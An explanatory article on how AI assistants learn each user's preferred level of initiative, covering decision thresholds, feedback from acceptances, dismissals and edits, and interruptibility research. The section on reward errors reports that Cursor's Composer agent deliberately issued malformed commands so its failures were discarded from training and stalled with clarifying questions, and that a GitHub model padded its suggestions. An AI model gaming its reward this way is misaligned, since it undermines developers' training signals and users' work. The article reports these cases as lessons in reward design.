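# How AI assistants learn the level of initiative each user wants

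## What an initiative level is and how an assistant chooses one

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering email, writing code or managing a calendar. It usually waits for a request, but it can also act unprompted, by offering help or doing a job the person will probably want. Researchers call an assistant that does this proactive. An assistant's initiative level is how far it goes unprompted.

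People disagree about the right level, so any single default will annoy somebody. *Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) reports a survey of 42 users of software assistants. Ten percent did not mind interruptions, 14% would never tolerate them, and the other 76% accepted them if the reason was important and concerned them personally. Microsoft dropped Clippit, the animated helper in its Office programs, after widespread scorn from developers. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-source software now lets anyone run a personal agent around the clock on their own device. The choice of level matters more as a result, because such an agent has idle computing time that it could spend on work nobody requested.

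A designer can ask each user to choose a level of initiative or build a system that infers it from the user's reactions. Either way, the designer needs a scale of levels and a rule for picking one.

### Five levels, one calendar clash

Ruth has a dentist's appointment on Thursday at 3:00. On Monday, a colleague invites her to a project meeting on Thursday from 2:30 to 3:30. Her assistant, which has access to her mail and calendar, detects the overlap.

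If the assistant's level is *silent*, it does nothing, and Ruth either notices the clash herself or misses her dentist appointment. At *suggest*, it tells her that the two overlap and that everyone is free on Friday at ten, and leaves any rearranging to her. At *ask first*, it drafts the reply proposing Friday and waits for her approval before sending it. At *act and report*, it sends the reply and tells her so. At *act without reporting*, it sends the reply without telling her, and she finds out about the change when she next opens her calendar.

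The biggest step on this scale is from asking to acting. Suppose Ruth is too busy to look at her screen all day. The meeting stays where it was if the assistant's level is *ask first* or lower, but at *act and report* or higher, the assistant moves it unless she stops it.

Other researchers divide the scale differently. Schiaffino and Amandi separate a warning ("one participant never attends on Saturdays") from a suggestion of another date, and some of their users wanted only the warning. Oh and colleagues use three levels: *prepare* (the agent gathers material without showing it), *suggest* and *execute*. They also point out that the level depends on both the person and the task. For example, a developer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing every change to the application itself.

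### Whether, when and how far

Ruth's assistant shows her the drafted reply and she dismisses it. She may want to keep the meeting on Thursday and move the dentist, in which case the help itself was wrong. She may have been on the phone. Or she might have welcomed a note about the clash but resents a program drafting mail in her name. A single dismissal doesn't show whether the assistant was wrong to step in, chose a bad time, or did too much.

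The three can vary separately in practice. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that timing affected whether people accepted help. They often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent scheduled the work for their inactive hours, even if they then had to correct the result. How far the agent went affected their trust, which fell sharply after an agent once went further than they liked or stopped short, even though the agent had done the task correctly.

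### The decision rule

The usual way of deciding whether to step in comes from Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which treats the decision as a bet. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may make the next move. The assistant cannot know whether the user wants a given action, so it estimates a probability, p, from what it observes. The assistant either acts or stays silent, and the user either wants the action or does not, which gives four possible outcomes, each with a value to the user.

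Acting has an expected value of

p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)

and silence has an expected value of

p × (value of silence when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of silence when unwanted).

Let g be what the user gains if the assistant performs a wanted action rather than staying silent. Let c be what the user loses if it performs an unwanted one rather than staying silent. Subtract the second line from the first, and the advantage of acting is p × g − (1 − p) × c. This is positive exactly when

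p > c / (c + g).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. If Ruth has g = 1 and c = 3, an unwanted action is three times as bad for her as a wanted one is good, and her threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. Her colleague Tom also has g = 1, but a needless action bothers him less, so his c is 1 and his threshold is 0.5. If the assistant has the same evidence about both and puts the probability that each wants an action at 0.6, it should act for Tom and stay silent for Ruth.

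Only the ratio of c to g matters, so a system that has to learn them doesn't need to measure anyone's annoyance on an absolute scale. The ratio changes with the situation, though. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and that failing to help matters more when the user is in a hurry. If concentration raises Tom's c from 1 to 4, his threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while he is concentrating.

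The formula also includes only immediate effects. In the study by Oh and colleagues, returning to the preferred behaviour did not necessarily restore the trust participants had lost, so an accurate estimate of c should include some of the help the user will refuse later.

### What asking does to the threshold

Asking is a hedge because it does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want the action, but is slightly less useful when they do, since they have to answer the question. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 to both Ruth and Tom when they want the action and −0.5 when they don't.

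Asking beats silence when p exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, for both of them. Acting beats asking when the extra gain outweighs the extra risk. For Ruth the extra gain is 0.2 and the extra risk is 2.5, so the assistant should act only when p exceeds 2.5 / 2.7, or 0.93. For Tom the extra risk is only 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. Each user now has two thresholds instead of one, and the assistant asks when p falls between them. That range is much wider for Ruth. At p = 0.6 the assistant asks both of them, while at p = 0.8 it acts for Tom but still asks Ruth.

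On a day when a question has a penalty of 0.9 for Tom, almost as large as that for an unwanted action, asking isn't the best choice at any probability, so the band disappears and his old threshold of 0.5 returns. This explains the complaint that an assistant should either do the thing or leave the user alone. The same reasoning applies to five levels. Each level has its own gain and penalty, there are at most four thresholds, and any level that is never the best choice for a given user can be ignored.

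Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the estimate was below both thresholds, asked the user if it was between them, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above both. If LookOut could not determine the day, it showed the whole week, because doing less correctly is better than making a precise wrong guess. To time its actions, it used a separate model of how long people read a message of a given length before turning to their calendar. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

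### Learned confidence and hand-set thresholds

Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory had already built agents with two thresholds, without using decision theory. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Maes, Communications of the ACM, 1994) describes these agents, and the earlier *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how they worked. The agents handled mail and meeting invitations. Each one recorded what its user did in every situation, and in a new situation it looked for the most similar past ones, typically five. It then predicted the most common action among them, giving closer matches more weight.

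It then computed a confidence between 0 and 1 from the distances to the nearest agreeing and disagreeing cases, the number of each, and how many of the five were close enough to count. If the user accepted four of the five most similar invitations, all at distance 2, and declined one at distance 6, the confidence that the user will accept is 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or 0.92. If the declined invitation were at distance 1 instead, the confidence would be 0.5.

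The user set two confidence thresholds for each type of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered its prediction as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a log that the user could call up, so its behavior fell between *act and report* and *act without reporting*. Maes and Kozierok expected people to set higher do-it thresholds for actions that are hard to undo. According to *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998), an agent in the 1994 version whose confidence was below both thresholds consulted other agents before giving up.

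Fleming and Cohen thought it was wasteful for an assistant to do nothing when unsure. In their example, David Fleming sends a message with the subject "Hockey pool", but the user keeps mail from David in one folder and hockey mail in another. The two filing actions score 2.272 and 2.201, so the MIT agent would have low confidence and probably leave the message where it was. Fleming and Cohen added a third setting, a "bother" threshold, to determine when such a close call justifies asking the user. Questions that fall below the threshold wait in a box on the screen until the user opens it.

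In these designs the program learns p, or a proxy for it, and the person supplies c and g by moving a threshold. When the program can only act or stay silent, a threshold of 0.75 means that a mistake is three times as bad as a success is good, and a threshold of 0.95 means it is nineteen times as bad. Few people could produce such a figure if asked. Maes and Kozierok therefore proposed showing users a chart of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, against its confidence in each, so they could see the confidence level above which its errors stopped. Fleming and Cohen wanted the agent to monitor its own record and tell the user when the threshold needed changing. A system can also estimate c and g from the user's reactions, without any setting.

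Confidence is a flawed stand-in for p because an MIT agent's confidence measures how sure it is of what the user would do, not whether the user wants the agent to do it. Ruth may always decline Friday evening meetings and still want to decline them herself. Schiaffino and Amandi tested how much this matters with an agent that learned, for each kind of calendar problem, whether a user wanted a warning, a suggestion or an action, and whether to interrupt. It gave the right kind of assistance 70% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that relied on confidence alone. The gap was clearest for users who wanted only a warning about a frequent problem, because the confidence-based agent had become sure enough of the solution to propose it or carry it out. These figures come from 39 data sets based on preferences that 12 people described in interviews, so the test measures how well each method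 recovers what people say they want, which may differ from what they would tolerate on a working day.

### Scoring an assistant

Most studies of initiative report a few standard scores, all calculated from the same four counts. Suppose an assistant could step in at 100 moments, and the user wants help at 20 of them.

| | Assistant stepped in | Assistant stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| User wanted help | 16 | 4 |
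| User did not want help | 8 | 72 |

Precision is the share of interventions that the user wanted, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of wanted moments that the assistant caught, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. The false-alarm rate is the share of unwanted moments at which the assistant stepped in anyway, here 8 of 80, or 0.10. This rate can make an assistant look better than it is, because moments when nobody wants help are so common. Here it is only 10%, yet one in three interventions was unwanted. Accuracy is even more misleading, since this assistant was right 88% of the time and one that never intervened would be right 80% of the time.

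None of these scores depends on c or g. With Tom's values, the assistant in the table is worth 16 − 8 = 8 to him. With Ruth's, it is worth 16 − 24 = −8 to her, so she would be better off without it. Raising its threshold so that it steps in ten times, eight of them wanted, lowers F1 from 0.73 to 0.53 and Tom's total to 6, but raises Ruth's to 2. F1 counts a false alarm and a missed chance as equally bad, so a study that picks the assistant with the best F1 implicitly assumes that its users do too.

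The right-hand column of the table is also hard to fill in. An assistant that stayed silent seldom finds out whether the user would have liked help, so recall and the false-alarm rate usually have to come from people who label each moment afterwards or from a simulated user. A simulated user is a language model that receives a written persona ("prefers to approve all outgoing mail") and reacts as that person would. The idea predates this use of language models. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, invented a research group with a professor, her director and six students, gave each member habits and preferences, and wrote out each one's responses to several months of meeting requests. The agents' wrong predictions became much rarer as the record grew. Maes and Kozierok later warned that agents would probably learn more slowly from real people,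 who are less consistent.

Oh and colleagues have built a modern version, Proactivity-Gym, with ten scenarios that each run over seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario has three personas, who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. Across 23 combinations of language model and supporting software, skill at the tasks correlated only weakly (r = 0.34) with stopping where the persona wanted. Language models also judged trust, but their scores mostly followed how well the agent had done the work and changed little when it had gone too far or not far enough, which is what made the human participants trust the agents less. The same kind of model plays the personas, though that is a different task from judging trust. If a persona forgives an overstep more easily than a person would, a bold assistant will look safer than it is.

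## What acceptances, dismissals, silence and edits reveal

A simulated user answers every time, but an assistant with a real user has to learn from whatever that person does. Some of this is explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, such as a rating, a correction or a rule. Far more is implicit feedback, which the system infers from behaviour such as accepting, dismissing, ignoring or editing a suggestion. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the user and arrives all day, but almost every reaction has several possible causes. The table lists some of these causes for Ruth's clash between the dentist and the project meeting.

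| What Ruth does | The obvious reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the drafted reply | She wanted it | She was too tired to check it, or it was close enough to fix |
| Accepts it, then edits it | She wanted a draft, with other details | Fixing an unwanted draft was quicker than starting again |
| Undoes a change the assistant made | It should not have acted | It should have asked first or picked another time, or her plans have changed |
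| Dismisses a suggestion | She does not want this help | The moment was bad, the proposed time was wrong, or she wanted only a warning |
| Ignores a suggestion | The same as a dismissal | She never saw it, or she read it and dealt with the clash herself |
| Asks later for help the assistant withheld | It should have stepped in | She prefers to ask, or the need has only just arisen |
| Says "don't move meetings with Dana" | A permanent rule | A rule for this week, or for this one meeting |

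Events before and after a user's reaction can narrow down its possible causes. Most of the evidence comes from programming assistants, because they offer suggestions at nearly every pause in typing and log the outcome of each one.

### After the acceptance

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked pieces of AI-written code after 1,141 developers had accepted them. A code editor extension saved the file whenever a developer paused for a second, which produced 53,600 before-and-after pairs. Within 15 minutes the developers had abandoned 31% of the pieces, and 21% of first edits removed the code. A system that records only acceptances would count all of these as successes.

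The kind of edit is informative too. Of the later snapshots, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adapted it to the developer's purpose (renaming a variable, say) and 9% removed it. A developer who renames a variable is keeping the help and adjusting it, but one who tries to adapt the code and then deletes it has in effect rejected it. This was fairly common, as 23% of developers' first attempts at adapting the code were followed directly by removal. The data cover only accepted suggestions, so they can't show anything about the ones people turned down. The code also came from models of 2024 and early 2025, and developers may well delete less of what current models write.

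Leaving a text unedited is also ambiguous. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people revised ten AI-written summaries to suit a given audience. Of the 64 who finished, 18 took under five minutes, too little time to read everything, and another 16 changed nothing in the first summary, which the system had written before it knew anything about them. Gröner and Chiou excluded both groups, but note that an untouched summary can mean either that the system did well or that the person made little effort. A user sending an email under her own name has more reason to care than a paid participant, but she also gets tired, and approvals given out of fatigue are a separate problem.

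When an assistant acts first, users can reject the action by undoing it. Leaving it in place suggests approval only if they know about it. If Ruth's assistant moves a meeting without telling her and she doesn't move it back, she may be content with the change or may not have opened her calendar yet. The highest level of initiative therefore produces the weakest evidence about whether the user wants it.

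### Ignoring is not refusing

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot shows its suggestions as grey text ahead of the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept one. If the programmer keeps typing instead, the log records a "reject", as Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *When to Show a Suggestion?* The entry is therefore the same whether the programmer read the suggestion and disliked it or was looking at something else.

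In an earlier study, the same group asked 21 programmers to review their own sessions and label what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve states. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time. When it was also given the programmer's state, it was right 83.6% of the time. Much of what looks like an opinion about a suggestion therefore reflects the circumstances in which it appeared. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that several developers at a large technology company rejected suggestions because they came too often and broke their concentration, and one because they were slow to appear.

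A system can misjudge what a user wants if it treats suggestions the user never saw the same as those the user saw and declined. Suppose Tom's assistant makes 20 suggestions in a week and should continue only if the chance that he wants one is above 0.25. He accepts 3, dismisses 2 and doesn't respond to the other 15. If the assistant counts all 15 as refusals, its estimate is 3/20, or 0.15, and it stops making suggestions. If it leaves all 15 out, its estimate is 3/5, or 0.6, and it continues with great confidence. If Tom saw 5 of the 15 and decided against them, the right estimate is 3/10, or 0.3, which is just above the threshold. Whether the assistant continues can therefore depend on how it counts unanswered suggestions, which the engineer may have decided without thinking about it.

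An assistant that treats every unanswered suggestion as a refusal will count those that appeared while the user was in a meeting, and will then hold back when the user is at their desk. Ignoring unanswered suggestions altogether, however, would miss users who refuse by no longer looking. It is better to weight each unanswered suggestion by the chance that the user saw it, which requires some evidence of attention, such as whether the window was open.

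It also helps to record active refusals separately. In a November 2025 account of Copilot's "next edit" suggestions, GitHub reports how often developers see, accept and hide them. The April 2025 release showed 17.9% more suggestions, and developers told the company there were too many, even though the hide rate had fallen by 17.5% and the acceptance rate had risen by 10%. The May release showed 18.8% fewer. People will tolerate unwanted suggestions for a while without hiding them, so even a good behavioural measure can miss a complaint that they will readily make in words.

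### One-sided feedback

Users usually react when an assistant steps in, but they usually have nothing to react to when it stays silent. Because of this one-sided feedback, a system that learns when to speak stops learning once it falls silent.

Suppose Tom would accept 40% of a certain kind of suggestion, and the assistant should make such suggestions whenever the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The assistant estimates that chance as (acceptances + 1) / (suggestions + 2), a common way to avoid extreme estimates from little data. If Tom turns down the first three suggestions, the estimate drops from 1/2 to 1/5 and the assistant stops for good, even though the suggestions are worth making. The probability of this is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Now suppose Tom would accept only 10% but happens to accept the first suggestion. The assistant makes too many suggestions at first, but his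 refusals bring the estimate down. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the assistant keeps making suggestions, whereas one low enough to stop them never changes.

The main exception is when the user later asks for the information. If Ruth asks, "Does anything clash on Thursday?" after the assistant decided not to mention a clash, the assistant learns that it probably missed a chance to help. Mozannar and colleagues recommend that programmers always have a shortcut for revealing a hidden suggestion. They suggest it as a way to override the system, but it would also produce this kind of evidence. However, people ask only for things they know the assistant can do. They also choose when to ask, so a request on Wednesday doesn't prove that an interruption on Monday would have been welcome.

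Records of finished work reveal little about when an assistant should hold back. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. These show the final state of the code but leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and almost every case in which the right move was to do nothing. The resulting model was reluctant to touch unfinished code and often did nothing. GitHub then recorded real editing sessions from volunteers, and later added more "no-edit" examples when developers found the model too eager. A system can also gather evidence by occasionally making an offer it expects the user to refuse or, like an assistant called Coco, by looking back for opportunities it missed.

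### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

Mozannar and colleagues used Copilot's logs to decide which suggestions to hide. Their reasoning is the decision rule from Horvitz, who is one of the co-authors, with time as the currency. Reading a suggestion takes V seconds. If the programmer accepts it, they save the time it would have taken to write the code, W, but spend E on editing. Leave aside the wait for the suggestion to appear. A rejected suggestion then costs V and an accepted one gains W − E − V, so the threshold c / (c + g) becomes

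V / (W − E).

A suggestion that takes 3 seconds to read and saves 15 if accepted is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is above 0.2. The researchers could not apply this rule directly. Their best model for predicting reading time from the log explained only 13% of the variation, and they judged editing and writing time even harder to predict. Instead, they predicted acceptance and chose a fixed cut-off.

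The data covered about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft over two weeks. One model looked at the code alone and, when it was sure enough, decided whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generated one. Otherwise, a second model judged the finished suggestion. In a test on past sessions, the two models together could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. If computing time were ignored, they could hide 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

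Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted about 225. The second setting would hide 529 of the 1,000, including about 46 that programmers had accepted, so a fifth of the useful ones would be lost. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to about 38% for the suggestions still shown. (The paper gives 45.6% and calls that a likely overestimate.) The milder setting would lose about 13 of the 225. These figures come from replaying old logs, which can't show whether programmers would have finished sooner. According to the paper, only a user study could settle that.

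The replay was possible only because Copilot at that time offered a suggestion at nearly every pause, so the log recorded how users reacted at almost all of them. GitHub has since added a simple version of the filter. Logs collected since then lack the suggestions it hid, so a later filter trained on those logs cannot learn which of the hidden suggestions people would now accept.

Adding the programmer's identity to Mozannar and colleagues' model of reactions to Copilot suggestions raised its AUC only from 0.780 to 0.795 on new sessions by programmers in its training data. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one.) Jiang and colleagues, using 66,329 logged interactions from another company, found that a developer's past acceptance rate was among the strongest predictors. These results are compatible because the Copilot model already had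 each person's last five reactions, and identity added little to them. A high past acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since the developer may enjoy being helped or may do work that is easy for the model.

### Cursor Tab: one threshold for everyone

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Tab model on people's reactions, which changes the model itself, whereas a filter does not. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes the method. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model varies its behaviour and training strengthens whatever earned a higher numerical reward.

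In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is higher than the zero for silence exactly when p is above 0.25, the threshold that the rule c / (c + g) gives for g = 0.75 and c = 0.25. A model that maximizes its reward will behave as if it had this threshold, without being given one. A designer can choose a different threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and depends on the length of the suggestion, among other things.

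The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of typing hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 100 suggestions and people accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and people would still accept about 25, so they would have about 21 fewer useless suggestions to look at.

Because training reinforces what the current model has just tried, Cursor needs user reactions to that model, not its predecessor. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Random variation in the model's behavior also gives some protection against one-sided feedback, since the model occasionally makes suggestions where it normally would not. This protection weakens as the probability of making a suggestion approaches zero.

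All of this trains one model for everyone. A developer with Ruth's threshold of 0.75 gets 0.25 like everybody else, and her rejections only shift the average a little. Other companies have run into the same limit. Windsurf, a competing editor, found that its testers disagreed about which autocomplete model was better because they wanted different behaviour, and it added a setting for this. Some developers told GitHub that its model was too eager, while others wanted it to step in more often. In late 2025 GitHub was exploring a version that would become bolder or more restrained for each person according to what they accept, dismiss or ignore.

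### When the reward is slightly wrong

A system can raise its acceptance rate without helping users more. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that a system choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance would tend to choose short ones, since the first line of a correct answer is always at least as likely to be right as the whole. To test this, they took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off after every possible token (a word or piece of one), and used their acceptance model to pick the version most likely to be accepted. Ideally, this would be the complete solution. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the model picked a version that ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40.

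Their model had seen only Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, so the experiment alone is only suggestive. GitHub's experience makes the finding convincing. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), the company had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. The new target caused a different problem, because an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its suggestions with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty.

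Cursor had a similar problem with the initiative of its agent Composer, which carries out whole tasks by editing files and running commands. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. It compares versions on live users by measuring, among other things, how often the agent's edits stay in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied reply. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that part of the reward came from the edits the agent made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

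Asking is often right, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward didn't account for how much a question can bother the user. In the earlier example, an unwanted question was worth −0.5 to Ruth and Tom. If that value is set to zero, the agent does better by asking than by making any edit that might go wrong. Such an agent would seem considerate to the user, at least at first. Composer had already learned a cruder way to avoid bad scores. Cursor used to discard any example in which the agent issued a malformed command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. In both cases, the training data left out a bad outcome, so the model learned to favor it.

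### Learning from edits

An edit reveals more than an acceptance or a dismissal because it shows what the person wanted instead. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the preference behind each edit, which they call latent because the user never states it. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps a written list of preferences. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones (one or five) and asks the model to merge their stored preferences into a single description, such as "bullet points, brief". It then writes a draft to fit that description. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER counts the tokens they inserted, deleted or replaced. If the count is very small, CIPHER stores the description it just used. If not, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits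 and stores the answer.

The test had 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating a user whose preferences varied by type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER cut the total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A simpler method, which inferred one preference from the early rounds and applied it everywhere, led to about a third more editing of summaries than no learning at all, so a wrong guess about what the user wants can be worse than a generic draft.

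There is little evidence from people. Gao and colleagues had three people edit 20 drafts. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a version that knew the true preference. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to enforce, so this doesn't show that the method can find out what somebody wants. Gröner and Chiou came closer to testing that by running simplified versions of the method, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with their 30 remaining participants. The simulated users edited less after a single example. With people, a system that received their previous edits as examples showed no significant improvement. One that kept a running list of preferences did improve, but its eight participants seemed mostly to be cutting sentences, and the researchers didn't trust the result.

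The sample is small, and Gröner and Chiou left out the step that looks up similar documents, so their results don't refute CIPHER, but they do explain why results with simulated users look so good. For an audience of children, GPT-4o's revisions averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. The model rewrote thoroughly and in a consistent style, which made its preferences easy to infer, while people made the smallest change that would do. One inferred preference was that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't include the original or final length, and the later summaries got no shorter. CIPHER also treats an unedited draft as confirmation, which is riskier with people because some leave drafts alone when they can't be bothered to edit them.

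An edit can also support more than one lesson. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three. The system can imitate the edited text, which works badly if the user fixed only the worst parts. It can learn only that the edited text is better than the original, which holds even when neither is very good. Or it can learn to write drafts that need less editing, though it then has to guess how much editing an unedited draft would need. They prove that the relative strengths of the three depend on the user and the data. So they train a model on each lesson, plus one that combines the first two. During use, the system tries all four and increasingly favours those whose drafts people edit least. This did better than relying on any single lesson, again with simulated users.

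Current models are also poor at predicting a developer's final code from an early edit. Liang and colleagues gave several models a piece of AI-written code and the developer's first change to it, and asked for the final version. On 15 test problems, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. Of the errors made by the strongest models, 71% came from undoing the developer's change, in one case deleting a comment the developer had just added. Smaller models trained on the developers' edits more often made the opposite mistake of leaving the code exactly as it was after the developer's first change.

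Most of these methods were designed to learn style. An assistant learning how much initiative to take needs to sort edits first, because a changed greeting may be useful for next time but a changed date is not. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans and sends outreach emails, does some of this sorting. It instructs its language model to learn from an email edit only if the edit concerns format or style, and it summarizes edits to a plan separately, noting whom the user removed and at what stage. Suppose Ruth keeps the assistant's draft to her colleague but deletes the line "I have moved your appointment to Friday". Her edit is about initiative, and a system that treats it as a style edit will learn to write shorter emails.

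### Corrections in words

A stated correction removes most of the guesswork about what the user objected to, but not about how broadly the objection applies. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that turns a correction into a lasting rule, prepares a procedure for checking the rule where it can, and applies both in later tasks. In comparing ways of storing corrections, the paper stresses that the record of a preference must also show when it applies and how to tell whether the agent has met it.

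The assistant can easily check that it is following "Don't move meetings with Dana" by looking at the invite list before it sends anything. "Stop being so pushy" is just as sincere but much harder to turn into a rule, because Ruth might mean the number of messages, their timing or the drafts in her name.

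## Predicting when a person can be interrupted

If Ruth's complaint about pushiness is about timing, her assistant can keep offering the same help but at better moments. To do that, it needs to estimate her interruptibility, meaning how little an interruption would disrupt her at a given moment. Researchers first built such estimates around 2000, mostly to decide when a computer should announce a message or put through a call.

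### From signals to a cost

Models predict whether a person can be interrupted from signals a computer or phone can detect, such as the application in use, typing and window-switching, the time of day, whether anyone is talking, calendar entries, and whether the person has just finished a piece of work. Each signal is unreliable by itself. For example, people don't always attend the meetings on their calendars, so Horvitz (2005) used two models in Bayesphone, a prototype that handled incoming calls. One predicted how disruptive an interruption would be, and the other predicted whether the user would attend the meeting.

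Training also needs a label for how interruptible the person was at each moment. People can supply one by rating how busy they are. Otherwise the system has to infer it from behaviour, such as how long someone takes to look at a notification and whether they click it or swipe it away.

The output should be a cost. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption when their cost of being interrupted was low, medium or high. The expected cost of interrupting now is

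p(low) × price when low + p(medium) × price when medium + p(high) × price when high.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to three increasing levels of busyness for Ruth. She would pay $0, $1 and $4 at those levels to avoid a phone call, and $0, $0.10 and $0.50 to avoid a silent note on the screen. The expected cost is $2.30 for the call and $0.28 for the note, so she can be too busy for a call and still have time for a note.

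Predicting that Ruth can be interrupted does not show whether she wants the help. She may be idle between two tasks and still not want a program drafting her mail, or deep in a report and glad to hear that she is about to miss the dentist. The threshold rule can account for both questions. It put Ruth's threshold at 3/4, based on a gain of 1 and a loss of 3. Now suppose the interruption itself makes her worse off by k, whether or not she wants the help. Her gain falls to 1 − k, her loss rises to 3 + k, and her threshold becomes (3 + k)/4. At k = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8. At k = 1 it reaches 1, so even help that she certainly wants should wait. Timing models estimate k. Estimating the probability that she wants this particular help takes separate evidence, and a click or a dismissal can depend on both the timing and whether she wanted the help.

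### Studies of people in offices

Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work while software logged their computer use, calendar, gaze direction and any conversation. Each person then watched the video and marked when interrupting them would have become more or less disruptive. The researchers cut five hours of recordings from each of the two main participants into two-second slices. They trained a Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another, on 85% of each person's slices. It predicted the right level of disruption for 73% of the remaining slices for the first person and 64% for the second. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right for 53% and 37%.

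The scores would probably be lower on a new day. The test slices were a random sample, and the first person's state changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, about once every minute and a half. Almost every test slice therefore came within seconds of training slices with the same label and nearly the same inputs.

For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a loudspeaker prompted the occupant to rate their current interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). Of the 672 ratings collected, 32% were 5s.

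The researchers also tested how well people judge interruptibility. Forty observers watched 15 or 30 seconds of video from just before a rating and guessed that rating. They got 30.7% right on the five-point scale, when always guessing 5 would have scored 29.4%. They did better at separating 5s from all other ratings, with 76.9% right. Half of all guesses rated the person as more interruptible than the person had reported, and only 19% rated them as less interruptible. The researchers suspect that anyone who wants to interrupt has this bias.

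To build the model, coders marked the recordings for 24 kinds of event that a sensor could plausibly detect, such as the occupant talking on the phone, an open door or a visitor. The best model distinguished 5s from other ratings with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68% for always answering "not a 5". The 30 most informative features all concerned talking or the telephone. The labelling partly explains this. In 54 cases, a quarter of all the 5s, the occupant heard the question but didn't answer, nearly always because they were on the phone or had a visitor, and the researchers recorded a 5.

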